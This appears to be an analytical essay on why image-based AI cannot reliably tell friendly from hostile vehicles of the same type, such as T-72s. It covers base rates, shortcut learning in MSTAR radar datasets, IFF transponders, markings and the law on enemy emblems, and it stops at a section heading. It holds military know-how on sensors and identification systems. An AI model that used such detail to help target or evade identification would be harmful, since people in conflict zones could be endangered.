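In the new sector, the T-72 model's 90% is no longer calibrated, since only 30% of the tanks are hostile. Nothing on the operator's screen would indicate this. The 90% accurately summarizes the developers' image collection, but the collection's proportions do not hold in this sector. The same might be true of a hypothetical case in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), in which a model labels a coalition T-72 hostile with 89% confidence.

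In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) point out that developers extrapolate a model's test results to new cases by assuming that those cases resemble the training data. In one of their hypothetical examples, a system ranks a site as a likely target because activity there matches patterns of hostile activity from earlier conflicts. The system recognises the pattern correctly, but its high confidence is misleading because the pattern now belongs to a civilian logistics operation that began after developers collected the data.

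Zhang and colleagues note that neural networks' probabilities are also often too high, even on data like the training set. Developers can usually reduce this error by adjusting the scores using labelled images kept out of training. But if 90% of those images show hostile equipment, the adjusted scores will reproduce that proportion.

A lookup list can make the problem worse. Suppose a model gives a tank a score of 0.97 for "T-72", and the software, which lists the T-72 as enemy equipment, displays "hostile, 97%". The 97% applies only to the tank's type. Nobody has calculated the probability that the tank is hostile, which would be 30% in the new sector.

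### What can get past the limit

A collection of 100,000 T-72s in the same proportions would let developers estimate the 90% more precisely, but the model still couldn't separate the two sides. A larger model couldn't either, because any model, present or future, is a function from signatures to outputs and so gives identical signatures the same output. Better calibration brings the model's probability closer to the base rate, and the image provides no basis for a more confident estimate.

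A new kind of evidence can overcome this limit. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, explains that when classes overlap, some uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. It adds that more data of the same kind cannot reduce this uncertainty, but measuring an additional feature can. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added.

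In the sector with 300 hostile and 700 friendly T-72s, the odds that a given tank is friendly are 7 to 3. Because the two sides' tanks have identical signatures, no improvement to the image model can change those odds, but other evidence can. Suppose a report places a friendly unit at the crossroads where the tank was seen, and such a report is nine times as probable if the tank is friendly as if it is hostile. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds by nine, to 63 to 3, a probability of about 95%.

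Sometimes the two sides' signatures differ, but the training collection doesn't capture the difference. Suppose the two armies' T-72s look alike from the front and differ at the rear, and the developers have only front views. They would learn nothing about the rear by collecting more front views. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a similar result for a simple mathematical case. All the training data come from one region, where they carry no information about the question, so no amount of data from that region reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from another region removes it.

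In practice, the collection might include a few rear views. Young calculates that when informative examples are a small share of the data, the number of examples needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to that share. If one photograph in 10,000 shows the rear, a collection of 1,000 will probably contain none. The developers would do better to photograph the rear of a tank themselves.

Young also gives a reason not to rely on agreement between models. Developers often train several copies of a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Young proves that under some forms of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not shrink. For example, ten well-trained copies of the T-72 model would all give 90%.

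### How alike are real vehicles?

The limit is a mathematical result that assumes identical signatures, but real T-72s differ. Armies fit different equipment, repair damage with whatever parts they have, and repaint at different times. Crews add their own storage boxes, and tracks and paint wear at a rate that depends on the ground. If such differences were large enough, TV might be close to 1 and a model could separate the sides well.

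Neither Parrish et al. nor Alblas et al. compared the same type of tank in two armies, so their recognition studies do not show how large these differences are. Whether a particular difference helps has to be worked out case by case.

A difference helps only if it correlates with the side and not just with an individual tank. For example, a model can learn that a tank with a particular dent in its mudguard is hostile. If the same tank also appears in the test images, the model will seem able to separate the armies, even though the dent doesn't help it classify other tanks. Developers should therefore count vehicles when they judge a clue, because 1,000 photographs of ten tanks are evidence about only ten tanks.

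A difference found in a small number of vehicles can easily be due to chance. Suppose developers examine ten T-72s from each army and find the bracket on three hostile tanks and one friendly tank. Four brackets scattered at random over the twenty tanks would split at least that unevenly 58% of the time. With 100 tanks from each army, a split of 30 to 10 would be very unlikely by chance. More data helps developers find real differences and bring a model closer to the limit, but it does not change the limit.

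The sensor also has to detect the difference. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 10 degrees, each pixel covers about 5 centimetres at 500 metres, so a 10-centimetre-wide bracket spans two pixels. At 2 kilometres, each pixel covers about 18 centimetres. A seven-metre hull still spans nearly 40 pixels, which may be enough to recognise a tank, but the bracket spans only about half a pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the general effect, in which classes that separate cleanly when every feature is available begin to overlap when some, such as part of an image, are missing.

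If the bracket can be made out in only half of the images that would otherwise show it, the total variation distance (TV) falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With equal numbers on both sides, the lowest possible error then rises from 40% to 45%. Mud, smoke or a hedge would have a similar effect.

Photographs that developers collect may give too favourable an impression of how visible small details are. Most of the public images that Alblas and colleagues gathered are sharp and centred on the vehicle. Their images from Ukraine are low-resolution crops from video frames, in which a bracket would be much harder to see.

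Even a real, visible difference between the two sides' equipment may not last. Base-rate correction assumes that each side's equipment still looks as it did in the training data. Lipton and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable where the label causes the appearance, as a disease causes symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the assumption makes no sense in weather forecasting, where today's atmosphere causes the label, tomorrow's rain.

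Allegiance only partly determines a tank's appearance. An army paints and modifies its own tanks, but a captured tank changes sides at once and may keep a bracket the enemy added until somebody has time to remove it.

In an extreme case, the friendly army captures so many tanks with brackets, and the hostile army receives so many replacements without them, that the proportions swap. The bracket now appears in 10% of images of hostile T-72s and 30% of images of friendly ones. With equal numbers on both sides, a model that still classifies tanks with the bracket as hostile and those without it as friendly would be wrong 60% of the time, which is worse than chance. Correcting the base rate would not fix this, since each side's share of the tanks has not changed. The developers would need new, reliably labeled images from both armies.

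## What does a model learn from one side's equipment, and how far does it carry over?

An army that needs labelled images of both sides' T-72s can photograph its own tanks at its bases, in good weather and from every side, while its images of enemy tanks come mostly from drones over the front. The two sets therefore usually differ in many ways besides the tanks themselves, and a model can use any of these differences to predict the label.

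### How one-sided data produce a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. Suppose developers collect 1,000 images of hostile T-72s, 950 of them in snow, and 1,000 images of friendly T-72s, 50 of them in snow. As before, a bracket on the turret shows in 300 of the hostile images and 100 of the friendly ones. A model that used only the bracket would misclassify about 40% of the images, and one that used only the snow would misclassify about 5%. Training therefore favours the snow, because the procedure has no information that the bracket is part of the tank and the snow is part of the weather.

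Developers normally set some images aside for testing. If they pick these at random from the same collection, snow predicts the label in the test images too, and the model scores about 95%. If the army then uses the model in winter, in the sector with 300 hostile and 700 friendly T-72s, all 1,000 tanks stand in snow. The model labels them all hostile and is correct for only the 300 that are. In July it would label them all friendly.

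The 95% score is consistent with the error limit for near-identical tanks, because that limit depends on everything in the image, and here the images differed even though the tanks hardly did. A high score on an allegiance test is therefore poor evidence that two armies' tanks look different, unless both were photographed under the same conditions.

Anyone looking through the pictures would notice the snow, but they might miss that every hostile image came from one model of drone or had gone through the same video compression. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes a possible case of this in type recognition. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, learned to name 11 kinds of target in radar images. It made the most mistakes on two troop carriers, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. These had been imaged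 at a different site from most of the other targets, and were the only ones the researchers had converted to JPEG themselves. The researchers suspect that the model picked up on the site or the file conversion, but they did not test this.

### Naming a vehicle that is no longer in the picture

The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from MSTAR, a collection of radar images that two US military research bodies and Sandia National Laboratory produced in 1995 and 1996. Its labels are vehicle types, so none of the results below test whether a model can tell which side a vehicle belongs to. The standard version has ten types, and each image is 128 by 128 pixels with the vehicle in the middle. Radar engineers call the ground around the vehicle clutter. Modern networks identify the type correctly about 99% of the time.

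Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya then repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scenery.

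| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes in training and test | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |

A model could identify a T-72 in a radar image from the grass beside it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the MSTAR scenes are all flat grassland, but that the height, density and water content of the plants affect how the ground reflects radar. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, the patch would predict the type, including in test images taken from an angle only two degrees different from the training images. That the vehicles were arranged this way is a guess, since the details of the collection that might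 settle it are not public.

Researchers described this flaw in 2004 and 2005, and a survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, lists it among the main weaknesses of MSTAR. MSTAR nevertheless remained the standard benchmark.

Shaya's frames show that the ground contains information about the vehicle's type, but not that a network uses this information when the vehicle is also in the image. Li and colleagues tested this in eight networks trained on whole images. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, replaced these regions with faint noise in every combination, and calculated how much each region added on average to the score for the correct type. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total, depending on the network. The network with the 50% share also had the highest test accuracy,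 98.2%.

The exact shares depend on what the researchers put in place of a missing region, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. An earlier experiment that Shaya summarises used a simpler method and supports the same conclusion. Blanking out the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as the 27% it reached with the vehicle blanked out. Part of that drop may come from how unusual an image with a blank region looks.

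The last column of the table gives the results when the link between ground and vehicle no longer holds. Shaya trained the network on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in a factory area, a town and woodland. The network scored 96.8% on fresh images from the training scenes but 22.8% on the new scenes. Hiding most of the background raised the second score to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

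But hiding the ground around the vehicle recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The square that Shaya kept was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle's box was 45, so about two thirds of the square was still ground and may explain some of the remaining loss. Radar energy also bounces between a vehicle and its surroundings, so the vehicle's signature can change with the scene. The experiment does not separate these causes.

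Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On MSTAR, it did no better than the ordinary network with whole images but 6 points better with the vehicle blanked out, so it had become better at identifying vehicles from the ground around them. It scored 16.8% on the new ATRNet-STAR scenes.

### What removing a shortcut can repair

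Developers can weaken a shortcut by cutting vehicles out and pasting them onto other backgrounds, or by penalising a model for relying on anything outside the vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) adds a penalty of this kind to existing models and reports better type recognition on MSTAR. Developers can also generate new training images. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), a language model writes captions that specify terrain, light and dust, and an image generator draws military vehicles to match. Developers could use such a method to show every type of vehicle in every kind of weather.

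These fixes make sense for type recognition, because a T-72 and a BMP-2 still differ when the background doesn't help tell them apart. Shaya's network scored 98.5% on MSTAR using only a square around the vehicle.

The same repair has a different effect on a model that separates friendly T-72s from hostile ones. If the developers in the snow example paste all 2,000 tanks onto the same mixture of backgrounds and retrain the model, snow no longer helps it tell the two sides apart, and the bracket is the only clue left. The model's test score falls from about 95% to 60%, or to 50% if there was no bracket. The new model is safer because its score is a fair estimate of how well it can separate the two armies' tanks when their numbers are equal, but a manager who compared the two scores would probably prefer the old model.

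### From one T-72 to another

A model trained on one army's tanks has to recognise tanks it has never seen. MSTAR allows a partial test because it includes several individual T-72s, each with a serial number. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), these tanks differ slightly in equipment, such as the side skirts that cover the tracks.

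In one test from *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the training images included only one T-72, number 132. The networks then had to classify images of five other T-72s as T-72, BMP-2, BTR-70 or BRDM-2 scout car. An ordinary network recognised 57% of these 2,712 images and misclassified another 25% as BMP-2s. The paper's method recognised 84%.

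These figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately mislabeled 30% of the training images to study how bad data affects networks, but the wrong labels don't seem to be the only cause. Another test in the same paper used the same individual vehicles for training and testing, and ten types instead of four. In that test, the ordinary network scored 86% with 20% of the labels wrong and 78% with 40% wrong. In the four-type test, it scored 58% across all the unfamiliar vehicles, including the BMP-2s.

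Networks do much better with correct labels. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports 98.36% accuracy on MSTAR vehicles whose configuration differed from those in training. So type recognition can carry over from one T-72 to another with slightly different fittings. Neither test covers tanks that two armies have maintained separately for decades, and in both tests the networks predicted only the type.

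The small differences between tanks cause another problem. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) trained a network to tell apart eight individual T-72s, which the paper describes as almost indistinguishable. The network identified the right tank in 97% of the test images. Those images showed the same tanks as in training, from an angle two degrees lower, and the network may have identified them partly by the ground they stood on.

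Suppose four of those eight tanks had belonged to one army and four to the other. A developer could have relabelled the images "friendly" and "hostile" and reported an accuracy of at least 97%, because confusing two tanks on the same side would no longer count as a mistake. As with the dented mudguard, the score would not show whether the model could tell which side a ninth tank belonged to, although having 2,188 test images would have made the score look reliable.

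### Known as friend, novel as foe

Some researchers have tried to infer an aircraft's allegiance from whether its type is familiar. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (Saeed, Atif and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for combat identification from satellite images that equates "known" types with friends and "novel" types with foes.

The system first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training uses images in threes: an anchor a, a second image p of the same type, and an image n of a different type. The loss is

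L = max{d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0}

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, set to 1. If the image of the same type lies 0.4 away and the other lies 0.9 away, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls the first closer and pushes the second away. Once the gap is at least 1, the loss is zero and training leaves those three images alone.

After training, the operators store the embeddings of a few images of each type the system should recognise. Adding a type takes about five pictures and no retraining. For a new image, the system finds the nearest stored embeddings and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the aircraft counts as known, and the system names its type from those embeddings. Otherwise, the aircraft counts as novel. The researchers chose the threshold on a separate set of images to best balance detecting novel types against mistaking known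 ones for novel.

They tested the system on 16 aircraft types that had not appeared in training, storing examples of 13 and withholding the other three. The best network reached an F1 score of 0.936 for separating known from novel types. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of relevant items that were flagged. For the novel class alone, which the design calls "foe", the score was only about 0.72.

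Saeed and colleagues also found errors in the original version of their public image collection, on which networks had earlier scored a perfect 1.0. Identical pictures appeared in both the training and test sets, and many labels were wrong. Twelve specialists, including pilots, helped clean up the data, which makes the 0.936 more credible.

Even so, it measures whether the system can tell when it has no stored pictures of an aircraft type. The test labels were aircraft types, and the collection includes civilian airliners as well as military aircraft. An airliner would count as a friend or a foe depending on whether someone had stored a few pictures of it.

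The design fails on a platform that both sides use, whether or not the operator stores it as known. If a French operator in 1991 had stored a type of jet that Iraq also flew, the system would have marked Iraqi jets of that type as friends, a hostile-as-friendly error. If he had left it out, the system would have marked the French ones as foes, a friendly-as-hostile error. Moving the threshold would not have helped, because both countries' jets lie at about the same distance from the stored examples and would cross it together. A better embedding would have placed them even closer to each other.

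The design can also fail when the two sides share no equipment. An ally's new aircraft counts as novel until somebody stores it. Operators also have good reason to store enemy types, since naming them is a main purpose of a recognition system, but this rule classes every stored type as friendly. Saeed and colleagues suggest adding radar and infrared images. That might improve the recognition of types, but "known" would still mean only that a type is in the store.

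### How far type recognition carries over

Armies can rarely choose the angle from which they photograph a target. Shaya used the ATRNet-STAR vehicles to measure how much this reduces accuracy. Every network had 230 training images per vehicle, so only the radar's downward viewing angle could make a difference. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

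Another experiment resembles the situation of an army that has many images of some vehicles and few of others. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle models seen from both 15 and 60 degrees, and on ten models seen only from 15 degrees, then tested the networks on images from 60 degrees. They recognised the ten 9% of the time. Accuracy had been 22% when none of the 40 models had training images at 60 degrees, so the extra images of other vehicles reduced accuracy on these ten. The networks assigned 90% of the images of the ten to one of the other 30 models, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to associate the steep angle with the 30 models, because every training image from 60 degrees showed one of them.

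The same thing could happen with allegiance, although Shaya did not test it. If an army's overhead images all show enemy tanks and its ground-level images all show its own, a model trained on them may learn to associate the overhead view with hostile tanks. It would then mislabel a friendly tank that a drone films from overhead.

A US Air Force test is an older example of a problem with viewing angle. In December 2021, Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental target-recognition model trained on one sensor's slanted view of a single missile. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was around 90%. These are a speaker's rough figures, not results from a published evaluation, and the model is at least five years old. It was tested on finding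 and recognising missiles, not on identifying whose they were.

Newer models cope better with poor images, but unevenly. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at TNO of nine models from the CLIP family. The models' developers trained them on captioned pictures from the internet, so they can match a photograph to the words "T-72 tank" without special training, which suits users with few labelled images. The test covered 18 types of military vehicle, with about 50 photographs of each, and the labels did not include allegiance.

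On clear photographs, the models' accuracy ranged from 31% to 88.5%. The researchers covered between 0% and 100% of each image with grey patches, in patterns that imitated rain, snow, vertical bars, a missing grid or an object sliding across the view. Scattered patches reduced accuracy far more than solid ones. One model that scored 81% on clear images lost about 22 percentage points when bars covered 80% of the picture, and about 60 points when simulated rain covered the same area. Rain breaks up every part of the vehicle, while bars leave whole pieces visible.

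Training on the military photographs, known as fine-tuning, greatly raised accuracy on clear images. Its effect in snow depends on the measure used. The robustness score is a model's average accuracy over all levels of cover divided by its accuracy on clear images, so multiplying the two columns gives the average accuracy.

| Training on the 18 vehicle types | Accuracy on clear images | Robustness score in snow | Average accuracy over all levels of snow |
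|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Whole model | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |

Training only the final layer raised accuracy on clear images by 28 points but brought no benefit in snow on average. With 30% of the picture covered, that version was right 43% of the time, compared with 49% for the untrained one. Training the whole model did help in snow, and its robustness score fell only because its accuracy on clear images rose even more. A buyer who saw only the clear-image scores of 84% and 93% would think the two trained versions were nearly equal.

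Grey dots are a crude substitute for real snow, and the researchers ran each test once. Alblas and colleagues at TNO later looked for the groups of images on which such models fail. New paint can also cause a shift. For example, a model trained only on images of plain-painted vehicles has no examples of Russia's striped vehicles of 2026.

The newest systems recognise equipment types very well under favourable conditions. The vision-language model that had trouble with the BMP-2 and BTR-70 reached 98% on its 11 kinds of target. That score came from the best of five saved versions, chosen using the test images, and the five averaged 96%. The last version sometimes named vehicles that do not exist, such as "D-72".

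### Why better type recognition can make the allegiance label worse

Developers can often raise accuracy by using broader labels. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trained models on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR types and reached 87.9% accuracy. The models mistook 20% of the T-72 images for the older T-62. Counting both as "main battle tank" raised accuracy to 92.1%. The broader label helps an analyst who only wants to know where the tanks are, but it makes it harder to tell which side they belong to. Only one side may well have T-62s, while nearly every army has main battle tanks.

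More precise type labels stop helping once both sides operate the same precise type. Better recognition then makes it more dangerous to infer allegiance from type. In the sector with 300 hostile and 700 friendly T-72s, a system whose list of hostile types contains only the T-72 would label more friendly tanks hostile as its recognition improved. The ordinary network in the test on unfamiliar tanks recognised 57% of them, and at that rate the system would label about 400 friendly tanks hostile. That number would rise to about 590 with the paper's improved method, which recognised 84%, and to 686 with a network that recognised 98% of T-72s.

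The number of hostile tanks labelled correctly would also rise, from about 170 to 294. But at every stage 70% of the tanks labelled hostile would be friendly, the same share as among all tanks in the sector. The weak network avoided labelling 300 friendly tanks hostile only because it failed to recognise them as T-72s. Developers who trained it on more varied images, with correct labels and without shortcuts, would improve its type recognition and so remove most of that accidental protection. If the list classed the T-72 as friendly, the same improvement would cause more of the 300 hostile tanks to be labelled friendly.

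## What information other than the signature can separate the two sides?

In the sector with 300 hostile and 700 friendly T-72s, the odds that a given tank is friendly are 7 to 3. To improve on those odds, an observer needs evidence that turns up more often on one side than on the other, such as a radio reply, a position report, a painted symbol or knowledge of the day's plans. Most of this evidence confirms friends better than it exposes enemies, because only friends have a reason to cooperate.

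### Identification friend or foe

IFF, the exchange of coded radio queries and replies, works like a password. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the Mark XII, which US forces used in 1993. It sends queries at 1.03 gigahertz and replies at 1.09 gigahertz. In the encrypted mode, each query contains up to 32 pulses of coded data. The transponder, which sends the replies, ignores any query without a valid code, so an enemy cannot use false queries to locate it.

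A valid reply is strong evidence that the sender is friendly, as long as the codes stay secret. Armies therefore have to change the codes often and get the new ones to every unit. Some US air-defence units in Europe complained that handling the codes was so burdensome that it stifled training. Allies also need the codes and compatible equipment, and a temporary ally may keep the equipment when the alliance ends.

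A missing reply does not prove hostility, as the British Tornado shot down in 2003 showed. Neutral objects may not reply either, and some friendly crews switch their transponders off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this when entering enemy airspace in Vietnam because they feared that a reply to a query would reveal them.

Suppose a sector contains 700 friendly and 300 hostile tanks, and 90% of the friendly tanks but none of the hostile ones answer a query. The silent tanks are then 70 friendly and 300 hostile, so 19% of them are friendly. If only half of the friendly tanks have a working transponder, the silent tanks are 350 friendly and 300 hostile, and a gunner who treats silence as proof of hostility will be wrong about them more often than right.

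Partial coverage of this kind is a realistic worry. The United States cancelled the planned successor to the Mark XII in 1990, and its cost would have kept it off some vehicles. In 1993 engineers were still developing question-and-answer IFF for tanks, half a century after aircraft first had it. A tank system must also be quick, because US crews trained to fire within ten seconds of detecting a target, and good crews did it in six.

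### Reports of friendly positions

Vehicles can also work out their own positions, usually from satellite signals, and report them to each other by radio. A tank can use these reports as a form of IFF. Its computer calculates the target's position from the tank's own position, the distance measured by the laser range-finder, and the direction of the gun, then compares the result with the latest reports.

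A match means that a friendly vehicle is somewhere near that point. The Office of Technology Assessment put the accuracy of such a system at perhaps dozens of metres, so the friendly vehicle might be behind a clump of trees while the gun points at an enemy in front of them. The gunner may notice the mistake if the two sides use different tanks, but if both use T-72s, the enemy tank looks like the friendly one he expects to see.

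When no friendly position report matches a target, the target may be hostile or a friend whose radio has failed or whose last report is out of date. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, so a report two minutes old can be a kilometre out. A lost unit that thinks it knows where it is causes even more trouble, because it sends its neighbours a wrong position.

One proposed remedy for stale position reports is to send a message just before firing, warning anyone at the target's coordinates to answer at once. This replaces an old position with a current one, but a friendly unit with a broken radio will not answer.

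The Office of Technology Assessment cites a computer simulation in which giving forces either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF eliminated fratricide. If every friend's position were known exactly, anything elsewhere would have to be hostile or neutral. No army has had perfect information of either kind.

### Markings

A marking is part of a vehicle's signature, but the army chooses it, tells its own soldiers what to look for and can change it overnight. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition vehicles carried an inverted V in tape or paint that stood out on infrared devices but was fairly hard to notice with the naked eye.

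The marking has to be visible to the sensor being used. US researchers developed a small flashing beacon, the DARPA Light, for the same war. Soldiers with night-vision goggles could see it, but it did not show up in the thermal sights that US armoured vehicles used to aim. The goggles cost about a thousand dollars, so an enemy might have them too. A rotating heated plate did show up in thermal sights, although the exhaust from an M-1 tank could obscure it from some angles.

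Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, raise a similar problem with the red cross on hospitals and medical vehicles. People who launch a weapon from far away may be unable to see the emblem, so the researchers suggest adding radio signals that the weapon's sensors could detect.

Suppose that the two sides have equal numbers of a vehicle, and that the friendly marking is visible on 80% of friendly vehicles and 2% of hostile ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/2, or 40, so seeing the marking raises the odds that a vehicle is friendly from even to 40 to 1, a probability of 97.6%. No marking is visible on 20% of friendly vehicles and 98% of hostile ones, so the probability that a vehicle with no visible marking is friendly is 20/118, or 16.9%.

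At longer range, the camera detects the marking less often, on 30% of friendly vehicles and 0.75% of hostile ones. The marking is still detected 40 times as often on friendly vehicles, so seeing it is as strong evidence as before that a vehicle is friendly. But 70% of friendly vehicles now appear unmarked, and a vehicle without a visible marking has a 41.4% probability of being friendly. The table adds two other cases with invented figures.

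| Situation | Visible on friendly vehicles | Visible on hostile vehicles | Probability friendly if seen | Probability friendly if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close range | 80% | 2% | 97.6% | 16.9% |
| Long range | 30% | 0.75% | 97.6% | 41.4% |
| Enemy has copied the marking | 80% | 40% | 66.7% | 25.0% |
| Most friendly units have switched to a new marking | 10% | 2% | 83.3% | 47.9% |

The base rate also affects what a missing marking implies. In the sector with 700 friendly and 300 hostile tanks, about 490 friendly and 298 hostile ones would appear unmarked at long range. If a system displayed "no friendly marking" as a warning, most of its warnings would be about friendly tanks.

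Equipment that one army has added to its tanks can act as an unplanned marking. In *Examining the Impact of Image Augmentation on Object Detection and Classification*, Neykov (2025) trained a detector to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones when both sides use similar tanks. The examples include the Russian T-72B4 and the Czech T-72M4, upgraded variants with different reactive armour and storage boxes. Identical tanks would be harder to tell apart than the similar ones in this test.

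The collection had 1,069 public photographs, split 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Neykov used three sizes of YOLOv8, a fast object detector, and compared versions pretrained on everyday pictures with versions trained only on the tanks. Friend-foe accuracy was 84.6%, but it fell to 79.1% after Neykov added artificial fog, rain, snow, shadow, glare and compression to the training images. If both figures come from the roughly 107 test images, the difference is about six photographs. Errors were common in side views, where the distinguishing armour and boxes were hard to see.

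These figures may be unreliable. The paper gives a single accuracy for all the tanks, so easier comparisons may have raised the score. According to the text, the smallest model took 2.7 hours to train and the middle-sized one performed best, but the tables give under eight minutes and rank the smallest model first. Neykov reasonably concludes that reliable combat identification needs several kinds of sensor, but the experiment tested only photographs.

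### What the law says about emblems and captured equipment

The share of hostile vehicles with a friendly marking, 2%, would probably be higher if the law let armies copy each other's emblems freely. The main rule, Article 39 of the treaty Additional Protocol I, prohibits using an enemy's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms during attacks, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions*; text reproduced by the Case Matrix Network). According to the ICRC's commentary, the ban also covers preparations for an attack. Article 39 does not change the existing rules on espionage or on flags at sea.

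The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes improper use of the enemy's flag, insignia or uniform a war crime if it results in death or serious injury, according to the University of Nottingham's *Improper use of the military insignia and uniform of the enemy*.

The law treats a captured tank differently from the emblem painted on it. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) summarises the ICRC's study of customary law, which includes a rule that parties to an international conflict may seize an adversary's military equipment as war booty. An army may therefore send a captured T-72 into battle against its former owner, but under Article 39 the new crew should first remove or cover the old emblems.

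The tank's shape does not appear to count as an emblem. *Misuse of established indicators*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes emblems of nationality as visual objects that indicate a connection to a state, such as flags, insignia and uniforms. A tank design that many countries use hardly fits that description, and neither does a coded radio reply. The treaty's wording is less clear on whether a painted letter or a strip of coloured tape counts as a military emblem.

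So the law gives an observer some reason to expect few hostile vehicles to display friendly emblems in an attack. But crews may break the rule or drive a captured tank before anyone repaints it. CCDCOE also notes that it is unsettled whether the ban on improper use of enemy emblems applies in civil wars. Article 39 does not require an army to mark its own vehicles, so the absence of an emblem has no legal meaning.

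### Place and movement

An object's position and movement can be evidence of its side even when its appearance is not. If a surveillance radar detects an aircraft taking off from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that it is hostile. But the radar may lose the aircraft behind a mountain, or its echo may merge with that of a friendly aircraft nearby. When an echo reappears or the merged echoes separate, the operator can no longer tell which aircraft came from the enemy airfield.

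Soldiers usually assume that a vehicle approaching from the rear is friendly and that one cutting across the planned direction of advance is hostile. These assumptions fail when friendly troops stray, as American scouts did in 1991 when they drove ahead of their unit. Pilots may treat every aircraft flying alongside a known enemy as hostile, although one could be a friendly fighter chasing the enemy.

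Armies can make location more informative by keeping their own forces out of certain areas. The Office of Technology Assessment describes strips of airspace that surface-to-air missiles defend and friendly aircraft must avoid, so missile crews can treat anything inside as hostile. During the Gulf War, friendly aircraft entered such areas many times. No missile hit them, because the Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. A model that had learned to treat presence in these areas as evidence of hostility would have mislabelled all of those aircraft.

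Movement can also indicate what an aircraft is doing, but an attacking manoeuvre is only indirect evidence of its side, because a friendly pilot who has mistaken the observer for an enemy will also point his aircraft at the observer.

### What soldiers know

The US Army trains soldiers to recognise vehicles through a programme called Recognition of Combat Vehicles. Melfi and David criticise its test, which uses still images, often of poor quality, taken from the front and side. Drone operators see vehicles from above, often through a thermal camera, and rarely train with images from their own drones.

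In one recent exercise in Germany, a US brigade had more than 40 misidentifications, including cases where soldiers reported friendly BTRs (Soviet-designed wheeled troop carriers) as belonging to the opposing force. In Allied Spirit 25-01, forward observers and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted friendly Czech T-72s. Melfi and David do not say how many vehicles the soldiers identified correctly, so their figures do not give an error rate.

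They recommend a course based on drone images taken by day and night, vehicle profiles for each theatre, and a second person to check before anyone fires. Such training could teach soldiers that a friendly unit has T-72s and, if the camera can show the difference, how a Czech T-72 differs from an opposing one. The soldiers in the exercise had assumed that any Soviet-pattern vehicle was hostile. Learning about the Czech tanks would have corrected their estimate of how many such vehicles were hostile, even if every tank looked the same.

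Stress can distort how people use this knowledge. In training, air-defence crews who had just come under attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. At the US Army's National Training Center, fratricide was less common at shorter ranges, where vehicles are easier to recognise, but it rose again at very short range. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this rise to the confusion of close combat.

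### Combining the evidence

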